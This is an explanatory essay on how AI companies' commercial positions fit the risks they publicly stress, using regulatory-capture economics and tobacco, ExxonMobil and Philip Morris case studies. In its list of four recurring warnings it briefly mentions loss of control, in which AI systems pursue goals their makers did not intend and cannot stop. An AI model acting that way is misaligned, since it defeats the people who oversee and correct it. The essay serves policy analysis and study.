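# How commercial interests have shaped which AI risks get publicly emphasized

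## Who gains from which warning

Companies that build artificial intelligence, sell the chips it runs on or invest in it discuss its dangers publicly in legislative testimony, comments on proposed rules, essays and interviews. They stress different dangers even though they have access to much the same research, and the dangers a company stresses often fit the way it earns its money. Economists have studied similar patterns in oil, trucking and banking since at least the 1970s, and they still disagree about how much such a fit proves.

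On 15 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed about how fast AI should be developed when they spoke one after the other at a software conference in San Francisco. Amodei repeated his call to slow development. Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can" (quoted from the Guardian in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026) gives more of their reasoning. Amodei compared AI to a car with faulty brakes, whose maker should first check its own practices, then agree standards with its industry, then seek international cooperation. He said present uses capture only 5 to 10% of AI's potential value, so the market could keep growing during a slowdown. Huang called safety an engineering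 problem that does not compete with speed, and saw no need for new laws. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and Elon Musk of SpaceX, whose companies all train large models, had expressed sympathy with Amodei's concerns. Nvidia sells the hardware for such training and stands to lose orders if it slows.

### Four warnings and the companies they suit

Four warnings recur in these disputes, and each usually comes with a remedy.

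The misuse warning concerns people who use AI deliberately to do damage, for example by attacking computer networks or working on weapons. Its remedies are testing models before release and controlling who may use them. The openness warning concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their makers cannot recall them or monitor their use, so the proposed remedy is some limit on release. The existential warning concerns human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, most often through loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and cannot stop. People who give this warning have asked for licences, compulsory testing and slower development. The China warning is that a rival state will get the most capable AI first, and its remedies range from lighter rules at home to limits on selling chips abroad. *Mutually Assured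 Deregulation* (2025) calls the argument for lighter rules the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the race, and argues that the policy fails even on national security grounds.

If a company makes money from a warning, it does so through the remedy for the risk. The table shows what one would expect for each of four ways of earning money in AI.

| How the company earns money | Warnings that would pay | Warnings that would cost |
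|---|---|---|
| Sells access to closed models, which users reach only through its own service | Misuse and openness, because it can monitor and cut off users and its open rivals cannot; existential risk, if the remedy is a licence it can afford | Existential risk, if the remedy is a halt that binds it |
| Releases open-weight models | China, if the argument is that foreign open models will fill any gap | Openness, and misuse if the remedy is control over every user |
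| Sells chips or cloud capacity | China, if the remedy is to build faster at home | Existential risk, if the remedy is less training; China, if the remedy is export limits |
| Invests in start-ups | China, if the remedy is fewer rules for young companies | Any warning whose remedy is a fixed cost per company |

These predictions are based on companies' commercial positions, and they are hard to test because large companies hold several positions at once. Google sells access to closed models, rents out cloud capacity and also publishes open-weight models. A company's interests also depend on its rank within a market. A slowdown that binds everyone may suit the leading company, while a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that companies investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that prioritize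 speed.

Companies can be expected to talk less about dangers when no business gains from the warning. According to the same report, private actors have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as with AI-made intimate images, where the harm falls on the victims. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts. One of them, an AI ethics researcher, complained that heavy attention to text and image generation lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. A study of risk emphasis therefore has to include the risks a speaker leaves out, which are much harder to count than the ones a speaker names.

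### Why a company might want a rule

The Chicago economist George Stigler proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies lack the state's power to compel, and Stigler listed four things an industry may want from that power: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products (butter makers would like to suppress margarine) and fixed prices.

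Stigler's explanation of why industries often prefer rules to money is the part of his argument most relevant to AI. US limits on oil imports cost the public about 5 billion dollars a year in higher prices, when 2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted, whereas a barrier to entry keeps newcomers out. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

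Stigler also tried to show that interests shape the details of rules. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of freight if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farms owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks threatened railways mainly on short ones) and where roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was too weak to tell from chance.

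Stigler's theory does not imply that the biggest firms always win. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and under the oil quotas the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest could import 3.8%. His famous sentence is also too strong. An essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers now treat his theory and regulatory capture as the same idea.

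Stigler mostly treated an industry as a unit. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman looked at the firms within an industry and asked why a dominant firm would accept a cost in order to impose it on others. The older worry in competition law was predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. That is expensive, and the reward is uncertain. Raising rivals' costs pays at once, even if no rival leaves the market, because a rival with higher costs produces less and the leader can then raise its price or its market share. Salop and Scheffman's clearest example is a compulsory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the leader almost nothing.

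The strategy pays when the price rises by more than the leader's own average cost. In their model many small rivals follow a leader's price, and the rise at unchanged leader output is:

price rise = rivals' extra cost per additional unit ÷ (1 + (e ÷ s) ÷ (1 − m))

Here *e* measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, *s* how strongly rivals expand, and *m* is the leader's market share. If a rule adds 10 dollars to rivals' cost per unit, with *e* at 1, *s* at 2 and *m* at one half, the price rises by 5 dollars. The leader gains if the rule adds less than 5 dollars to its own average cost. If buyers do not cut back at all, the price rises by the full 10 dollars.

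However, much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed, meaning it does not grow with sales. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extends the theory to this case, which earlier work had mostly left aside. If a law required every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on audits and tests, a firm with $1 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.5% of it. A firm with $10 million would pay 50%, and would probably sell itself, close or never start. The large firm would gain if it made more than $5 million a year in profit from the customers its small rivals left behind.

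The law could still be a good one despite that arithmetic. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), observes that rules can do good on balance and still favour large firms. His examples are the US requirement that drugs be proven safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. A legislature can also exempt small firms, in which case the example no longer holds. The example also fits would-be rivals at the frontier less well than companies that adapt or deploy models. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that talk of regulatory barriers does not apply to billion-dollar training runs, and 5 million dollars is again 0.5% of a billion.

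A self-interested company still needs a public reason for what it wants, and often someone else supplies it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, recalled reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s and being surprised that some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly ones. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegally while their legal competitors are shut. The Baptists are sincere, and the bootleggers' profit has no bearing on whether drink does harm. AI disputes are harder to judge because one company or person may play both roles.

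### Why a match is weak evidence

Stigler held that one should deduce a law's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that method. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every public policy redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore offer a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because the benefit could come from coincidence, official mistakes or a rule that serves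 the public and also happens to help a company. Carpenter's chapter in the same book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, applies this point to several generations of research, which have repeatedly found that rules correlate with the wishes of industry but have rarely shown that the correlation was capture. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common.

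The standard weighs against some confident claims about AI. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. The majority worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of those expressed doubt. One of the two reasoned that developers had not yet made their products profitable, an argument that is much weaker now.

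Some groups also benefit from accusations of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues question whether companies are sincere when they make such accusations in ways that seem to serve their own interests. The accusation can also support a general case against legislation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites Stigler in arguing that AI statutes would entrench large technology companies and that courts applying existing law would do better. Start-up investors have as much reason to like that conclusion as large developers have to like licensing. Carpenter and Moss object to rejecting rules because of capture, since a partly captured rule may still leave the public better off than no rule.

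### Five explanations for the same pattern

When a company's warnings fit its market position, at least five explanations are available, and several can hold at once.

Critics usually have a deliberate strategy in mind, in which executives work out which rule would help them and choose a warning that supports it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up.

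In motivated reasoning, a person who would lose by a conclusion examines the arguments for it harder than the arguments against it, and ends up sincerely believing what is convenient. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, thinks no university or profession is immune to such biases, which can be unconscious. Outsiders find it very hard to distinguish motivated reasoning from strategy. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts Huang's remark in August 2026 that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control with his statement in September that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Strictly, the two are compatible. If his view did harden, Nvidia's business had hardly changed in those weeks, but Amodei's call had turned a slowdown into a live proposal. Both a strategist and a man sincerely irritated by that proposal would have reacted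 to it.

Under selection, the belief comes before the company. People who fear loss of control found or join companies built around that fear, as the former OpenAI staff who started Anthropic did, while people who find the fear absurd go elsewhere. Funding can have a similar effect. The same former staffer said that companies can support people who already agree with them, without changing anyone's mind. A founder whose belief came first did not invent it for profit, but might still find it hard to give up after ten years and many investors.

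Even if executives' opinions were scattered at random, the public would still see a pattern if officials and reporters repeated only the ones that suited them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the US Senate's *Oversight of AI* hearings of 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Presidents amplify executives' opinions too. 정 reports that Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed that they opposed AI regulation during a surprise phone call at a conference on 14 September 2026, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* records Huang's praise for the president's scepticism.

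The remaining possibility is coincidence, since with four warnings and four market positions, some will match by luck. A company's interest may also coincide with the public's, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal example. It models two firms that care only about profit. Once their AI exceeds a safety threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk rises with the distance past the threshold, but at a decreasing rate. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if that distance is small and race if it is large. A chief executive who cares only about profit could therefore sincerely call for restraint.

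### What each kind of record can show

To choose among these explanations one needs records, and every kind has its blind side.

A docket, the public file of comments that a US agency collects on a proposed rule or question, shows the position a company was willing to publish, in its own words, dated and next to its rivals'. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments in 40 AI dockets. Business commenters supplied less evidence than others in comments of equal length, and the study found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. The earlier computational studies it reviews found at best weak links between what commenters asked for and what final rules contained. Dockets are therefore good evidence of what companies emphasize, but poor evidence of whether they influence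 the rules.

US lobbyists and their employers must file periodic disclosures, which list sums of money and subjects but seldom positions, so two companies on opposite sides of a bill can file nearly identical entries. Because lobbying meetings are mostly private, Wei and colleagues relied on interviews. They report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Their sample was small, though, and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

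Securities filings are written for investors. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks to its business and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors, so its lawyers tend to list everything. The appearance of a danger on that list is therefore much less significant than a company describing a danger to investors while playing it down to legislators, or the reverse. Filings also cover risks to the company, which are not always risks to the public.

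Court discovery, which forces the parties to a lawsuit to hand over internal documents, comes closest to showing what executives knew and wanted. But it happens only when somebody sues, the documents usually emerge years late, and the opposing lawyers choose which ones to put before the court. Even a frank private document needs careful reading. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and satisfied a public demand. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one man with a stake in the matter expected. Finding out whether the commission obliged him requires looking at its decisions.

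## Tobacco and oil: denying a harm the company knew about

American cigarette makers are probably the best-documented case of companies whose public statements contradicted what they privately knew, because their internal papers eventually came out through lawsuits and whistleblowers.

In mid-December 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the industry's existence, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They brought in a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, the firm's president, John Hill, warned that people would put a flat denial down to self-interest. He advised the companies instead to ask for more science and to build and publicise a controversy, so that the public would think nobody yet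 knew whether smoking was harmful. The companies then set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which promised independent research. Hill & Knowlton ran it, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

### How the cigarette makers produced doubt

The committee announced itself on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. According to *TIRC Announced*, from an archive of industry documents, the advertisement was intended to reach 43 million Americans. In it, the companies promised to put people's health above every other consideration in their business and to cooperate with those who protected it. Abdalla and Abdalla write in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) that the companies already privately accepted the conclusions of the early cancer studies.

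In 1986 the committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, said it had given more than $130 million to independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this work was good science. It helped the companies because lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. They favored studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets, and basic cancer biology that left tobacco out. Most of the money therefore went to research unrelated to the effects of smoking, and no grant holder had to falsify anything. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received grants.

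The companies also paid people to speak for them. Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous tobacco connections who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* cites a Philip Morris memo that requested $6,000 for J. J. Boddewyn to write a report refuting, among other things, claims that Marlboro's marketing was aimed at children. Boddewyn also agreed to testify before a committee for New Zealand's Tobacco Institute for $10,000 plus travel. He did not disclose his industry ties in two reports from the 1980s, though in 1989 he wrote that working as a paid witness had biased him.

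The industry also sponsored scientific meetings and cited their proceedings, although later reviewers judged them poorer in quality than others. Some companies considered running advertisements that attacked flaws in hostile studies. *Fake News* reproduces a Brown & Williamson memo, by an unknown author, that explains the purpose: "Doubt is our product since it is the best means of competing" with the facts in the public's mind.

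Outsiders could hardly see this at the time, because paying for independent research into its own product makes a company look responsible. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research based on the internal documents to 1995, more than 40 years after the Plaza meeting. The documents also changed how scholars understood the industry's apparent cooperation. A 1989 planning paper for a large British company showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work and promoted them to avoid binding rules.

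The 1998 settlement dissolved the council and two other industry research bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports. In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She imposed only minor sanctions and complained that an appeals court had limited her options, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The companies delayed the corrective statements she ordered until 2017, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

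### ExxonMobil: one scale for private and public statements

ExxonMobil's record is less simple, because its scientists published good research on the harm. In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon scientists had warned managers about global warming since the late 1970s. The company replied that reporters had cherry-picked the documents, and it invited people to read them all, which Supran and Oreskes (2017) did in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

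They collected 187 documents and sorted them by how easily the public could see them: internal documents, peer-reviewed papers, other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and "advertorials", paid advertisements written like editorials, in *The New York Times*. They coded every document on the same scale, according to whether it acknowledged or doubted that warming was real, human-caused, serious and solvable. One of them coded everything. To check for bias, both independently coded a random 36 documents, and their overall ratings on whether warming was real and human-caused agreed in 89% of cases.

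They also tried not to judge early documents with hindsight. They treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt that humans were the cause as reasonable up to 1995, the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion.

| Kind of document | Number | Took a position on human-caused warming | Of these, acknowledged it | Doubted it could be solved | Touched on stranded assets |
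|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 3 (9%) | 7 |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 2 (3%) | 7 |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 9 (19%) | 10 |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 23 (64%) | 0 |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. The last column covers stranded assets, which are oil, gas and coal reserves that a company could never sell if governments limited emissions. They are a danger to investors more than to the climate. ExxonMobil's scientists discussed this danger, but the advertorials never did. The advertorials did warn at length about the economic harm of limiting emissions, such as factory closures and lost jobs.

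The peer-reviewed papers also reached a much smaller audience than the advertorials. The typical paper had 21 citations, while an advertorial cost about $31,000 in 2016 money and ran in a newspaper with millions of readers.

The study's figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without that allowance, only 3 of the 18 documents simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 11 mixed acknowledgement with doubt and 4 expressed only doubt. The memos therefore expressed less certainty than the 80% figure suggests, but they covered both sides of the question, while the advertorials mostly covered one.

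Supran and Oreskes also use "ExxonMobil" for Exxon and Mobil together, although the two merged only in 1999. The advertorials before then were Mobil's, including one from 1997 that called climate science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". The best-known memos were Exxon's, so for those years the study does not strictly compare one firm with itself. Mobil still had reason to know better, because in 1995 it had helped write an industry primer that rejected the contrarian arguments then in circulation. In 2000 the merged company ran a similar advertorial, "Unsettled Science", with a graph of sea temperatures from the Sargasso Sea. The scientist who had produced the data called this use of them "very misleading".

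There is also direct evidence of intent. A 1978 Exxon memo recommended climate research partly for its public relations value, and by 1988 the company's communications plan was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

To test whether the company could claim its scientists were only guessing, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared its old forecasts with what happened in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from other researchers.

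Ten of the 16 projections (63%) agreed with later observations of warming per decade within the margin of error, and 12 did after adjusting for the difference between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the actual ones. If each graph or table counts once, 10 out of 12 agreed on warming per decade, which is the 83% at the top of the range that Supran and colleagues report. The average projection was 0.20 °C per decade, compared with 0.19 °C for 18 academic and government models. The company's projections had a skill score of 67% and the independent models 69%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming.

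There are only sixteen projections, and several share a model or an author. Still, their uncertainty was close to that of independent work (21% compared with 16%), and none of the company's scientists suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. In 2015 the company's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because the models were not good enough. An Exxon projection from 1982 put the difference at 1.3 °C.

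In the 2023 study, Supran and colleagues chose such public statements as illustrations and did not count them. That study is therefore better evidence of how much the company knew, and the 2017 study is better evidence of a pattern of misleading communication. The researchers disclose interests of their own. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the first study, and by the second, Supran and Oreskes had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell fossil fuel shares. But the documents they analyzed are public, so other researchers can code them again.

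### Technology companies and universities

Abdalla and Abdalla could not make the same comparison for technology companies because no lawsuit had released the documents they needed, so they looked at funding instead. They searched the published CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received such money. Among the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received it, and 32 had some past financial tie if internships and doctoral funding are included.

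These percentages exclude the 118 of 267 professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish. If none of those professors had taken company money, the 52% would fall to 29%. Their tables also show that ethicists were no more likely to have company money than everyone who worked on AI, for whom the share was also 58% (48 of 83). The figures therefore show that the field depends on the industry, but not that companies sought out potential critics. The study also did not measure whether professors with company money reached conclusions more favorable to the industry than the others did.

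Abdalla and Abdalla think the companies' money distorts research, since people who need grants will drift towards questions that funders like, but they do not claim that the companies intend to influence academics. Their nearest equivalent to the tobacco lawyers comes from leaked Google documents, in which public relations staff told the company's own scientists to "strike a positive tone". They also point out that Google has made the same argument about funding, dismissing critical research by the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit, because Oracle, a competitor of Google, had funded the group.

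They admit that they chose tobacco partly to provoke a reaction. Colleagues had assured them that peer review was protection enough, but medicine had peer review too. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. AI research depends more on industry than cancer research did. Epidemiologists could study smokers without asking a cigarette company, but a researcher who wants to examine a closed AI system often needs its maker's permission.

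### Asking for more evidence

The other half of John Hill's advice was to demand more science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy work the same way. They print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess which is about AI. The quotations come from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress on tobacco in 1965, the climate sceptic Fred Singer in 1990, and a group of members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

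The similarity between the quotations is weak evidence about motive. The tobacco companies asked for proof while privately accepting the findings. The members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and nobody has shown that they believed otherwise. Even the climate example is doubtful, because the rule Supran and Oreskes used would have counted a 1990 company document expressing doubt that warming was under way as reasonable.

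Commercial interest is easier to find in two of the paper's other examples. Martin Casado, who argued against new rules until the added risks of AI are understood, is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in start-ups. A 2024 article calling for a high standard of evidence had 17 authors, 5 of whom had company ties that it did not list. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI businesses. The article later carried a note that some affiliations were missing, without listing them. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one group.

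Their policy argument does not depend on anyone's motive. They distinguish rules on what developers may do with AI from procedural rules, such as requirements to register large models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a reporting rule, because a government would use the reports to learn whether a ban is needed. Someone who sincerely wants evidence should therefore usually support procedural rules or explain why they would be too burdensome.

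Casper and colleagues answer the cost objection by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most demanding practices on their list. That is reassuring about the largest developers, but smaller ones would still have to catch up, as the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues.

The paper also gives a reason an ExxonMobil-style study of AI may never be possible. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write about dangers in documents that an opponent could obtain in court. A company that follows the advice leaves no memos to compare with its advertisements.

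### Companies that announce the danger

Tobacco and oil companies played down the harm their products did, while some AI companies publicize the risks of theirs. Dario Amodei's warnings about Anthropic's technology are the opposite of the tobacco industry's "Frank Statement". Jensen Huang's estimate of zero risk is closer to that statement in form, but calling his estimate denial in the tobacco sense would require evidence that he or Nvidia privately thought otherwise.

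A company that warns of a danger could still mislead the public in ways other than denial. It might privately think the danger is smaller than it claims, or stress one danger to draw attention from another, as critics of warnings about extinction from AI have alleged. It might also want the rules that its warning invites, and Philip Morris did eventually support regulation of cigarettes. The tobacco and oil cases therefore give no reason to trust a company merely because it admits to a risk.

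Supran and Oreskes's method would still work, because scoring documents on a common scale can reveal exaggeration as well as denial. A researcher would code a company's internal risk assessments, investor documents and public statements separately for each danger, since a company might be frank about weapons risks and silent about harm to its own users.

In 2023, Supran and colleagues checked the forecasts of gradual warming in Exxon's memos against four decades of thermometer readings. It would be much harder to test a company's private estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI, because that may happen once or never. A researcher could therefore find out whether the company believed its public warnings long before anyone knew whether the warnings were right.

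## Philip Morris and DuPont: companies that backed regulation of their own product

Tobacco and oil companies denied harm partly to avoid regulation. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, and the chemical company DuPont also resisted regulation for years, but each later asked governments to regulate a product it was still selling. Outsiders can follow much of the reasoning in both cases because Philip Morris's internal papers are public and DuPont's managers talked to researchers.

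### Why Philip Morris changed sides

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as medical devices. Philip Morris and four other companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris had already changed its position. Three weeks before the ruling, it had said it was open to some regulation, as Barker's 2009 law journal comment *Thank You for Regulating* points out.

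*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone) draws on about 3,000 internal documents, most of them from 2000 and 2001, and concludes that the company sought regulation mainly because of its bad reputation. In 1997 and 1998 the company's own polls found that 45 to 49% of Americans viewed it unfavorably. This hurt its stock price, political influence and employee morale. Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board in March 2001 that regulation was part of a larger plan to make people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company.

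Lawsuits were part of the problem because they frightened investors. Barker cites an $83.2 billion fall in the company's stock value in 1998 and 1999 alone. A better reputation might also help with jurors. When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris pointed to its support for FDA regulation as proof that it had changed.

A poll that the company commissioned in March 2001 suggested the plan would work. When people learned that Philip Morris supported FDA regulation, the share with an unfavorable image of the company fell from 50% to 35%. According to McDaniel and Malone, 63% of respondents in the same polling agreed that putting the FDA in charge of cigarettes would make people think smoking them can be safe. Respondents were predicting what others would believe, so they would not necessarily have been misled themselves, but the company had reason to expect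 a false sense of safety from the policy it was promoting. In UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), Malone said the result called for caution about any FDA bill that Philip Morris found acceptable.

Philip Morris also tested which explanation for its change the public would believe. Members of 12 focus groups found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, so the company mostly talked publicly about wanting predictable rules. When a company admits to a commercial motive, it may therefore have chosen that explanation because people will believe it.

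The executives also thought Congress would eventually regulate cigarettes, and they expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a future Democratic one.

### The terms it wanted

According to Landman, who writes for the advocacy site PR Watch and opposed the FDA bill, Philip Morris lawyer Mark Berlind warned in a confidential 1998 paper that existing law required the FDA to ban any drug or medical device it did not find safe and effective. No cigarette could meet that standard, so FDA control might end in "a new Prohibition". A law written specially for tobacco would remove that danger. PR Watch's *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?* describes five conditions the company drew up for such a law in 2000. The first was that adults keep the right to smoke.

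McDaniel and Malone found that Philip Morris gave members of Congress draft language and worked to pass two bills, by Representative Tom Davis and Senator Bill Frist, while trying to hide the extent of its support. Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill, yet Philip Morris's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, a letter to colleagues and an opinion article for Davis to use.

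Philip Morris's polling helped make the bills look moderate. The pollsters first had voters choose between no further regulation, which 53% preferred, and regulating the industry nearly out of existence, which 41% preferred. They then offered a compromise close to the company's own position, and 70% accepted it.

Health groups called the bills inadequate. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking group, challenged Philip Morris to endorse a stronger bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine instead (*If Philip Morris is Serious About FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, 2002). Philip Morris endorsed a Kennedy-DeWine bill in 2004, as did Myers's group. The Senate approved it, but the House did not.

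McDaniel and Malone (2005) thought Philip Morris probably knew the bill would fail and mainly wanted to be seen alongside the health groups. But a similar bill, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, became law in 2009, and the chief executive of Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, endorsed it in writing, which counts against their guess.

The law differed a good deal from what the company had wanted in 2000 and 2001:

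| Issue | Philip Morris's position, 2000–2001 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Banning cigarettes or removing all nicotine | The FDA should have no power to do either | Forbids the FDA to do either |
| Harmful ingredients | Removal only if the taste does not change significantly | The FDA may order cuts or removal, after weighing technical difficulty and the risk of a black market |
| Warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Large graphic warnings on front and back |
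| Words such as "light" | Keep them | Banned |
| Advertising aimed at adults | No new limits | The FDA may limit it, and so may the states |
| State powers | Keep a 1965 clause that blocked state warning labels and some lawsuits | States may restrict advertising and sales, but may not set standards for the product |

The company got the protection it cared about most, and lost on warnings, labels and much of advertising.

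### Dividing the health groups

Philip Morris had planned since the mid-1990s to win over some of its opponents. Project Sunrise, which it started in 1995 and meant to continue until 2006, was a plan to keep smoking and the company socially acceptable. Through one part, called "Fair Play", the company aimed to weaken the anti-smoking movement by working with groups it considered moderate and isolating the others. In a 1996 memo, Joshua Slavitt, the company's policy issues director, suggested that the industry could "accelerate turf wars and exacerbate philosophical schisms" among the groups.

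Slavitt thought that offering to pay for programs against youth smoking would help the company whether or not a group accepted. If the group accepted, Philip Morris could advertise the cooperation, and if it refused, Philip Morris could question its motives. In Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, the two sides never need to meet, but Philip Morris studied these groups, kept a database on them and chose which to approach.

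A member of the Sunrise team told colleagues that Philip Morris had encouraged a federal investigation of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. In 2003 the company reportedly negotiated with the same group over the terms of an FDA bill. After the bill failed, an executive publicly called the health organizations partners, and they wrote to demand that the company stop.

These papers are strong evidence that Philip Morris had a plan, but weaker evidence that it worked. References to Project Sunrise end in 2000, so no document shows that the later negotiations were part of it. Philip Morris also seems to have drafted opinion articles about the "extremism" of its critics that no newspaper published. But after 1998 the executives knew that outsiders might one day read what they wrote, so they may not have written down their frankest remarks.

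### Advertising limits and the market leader

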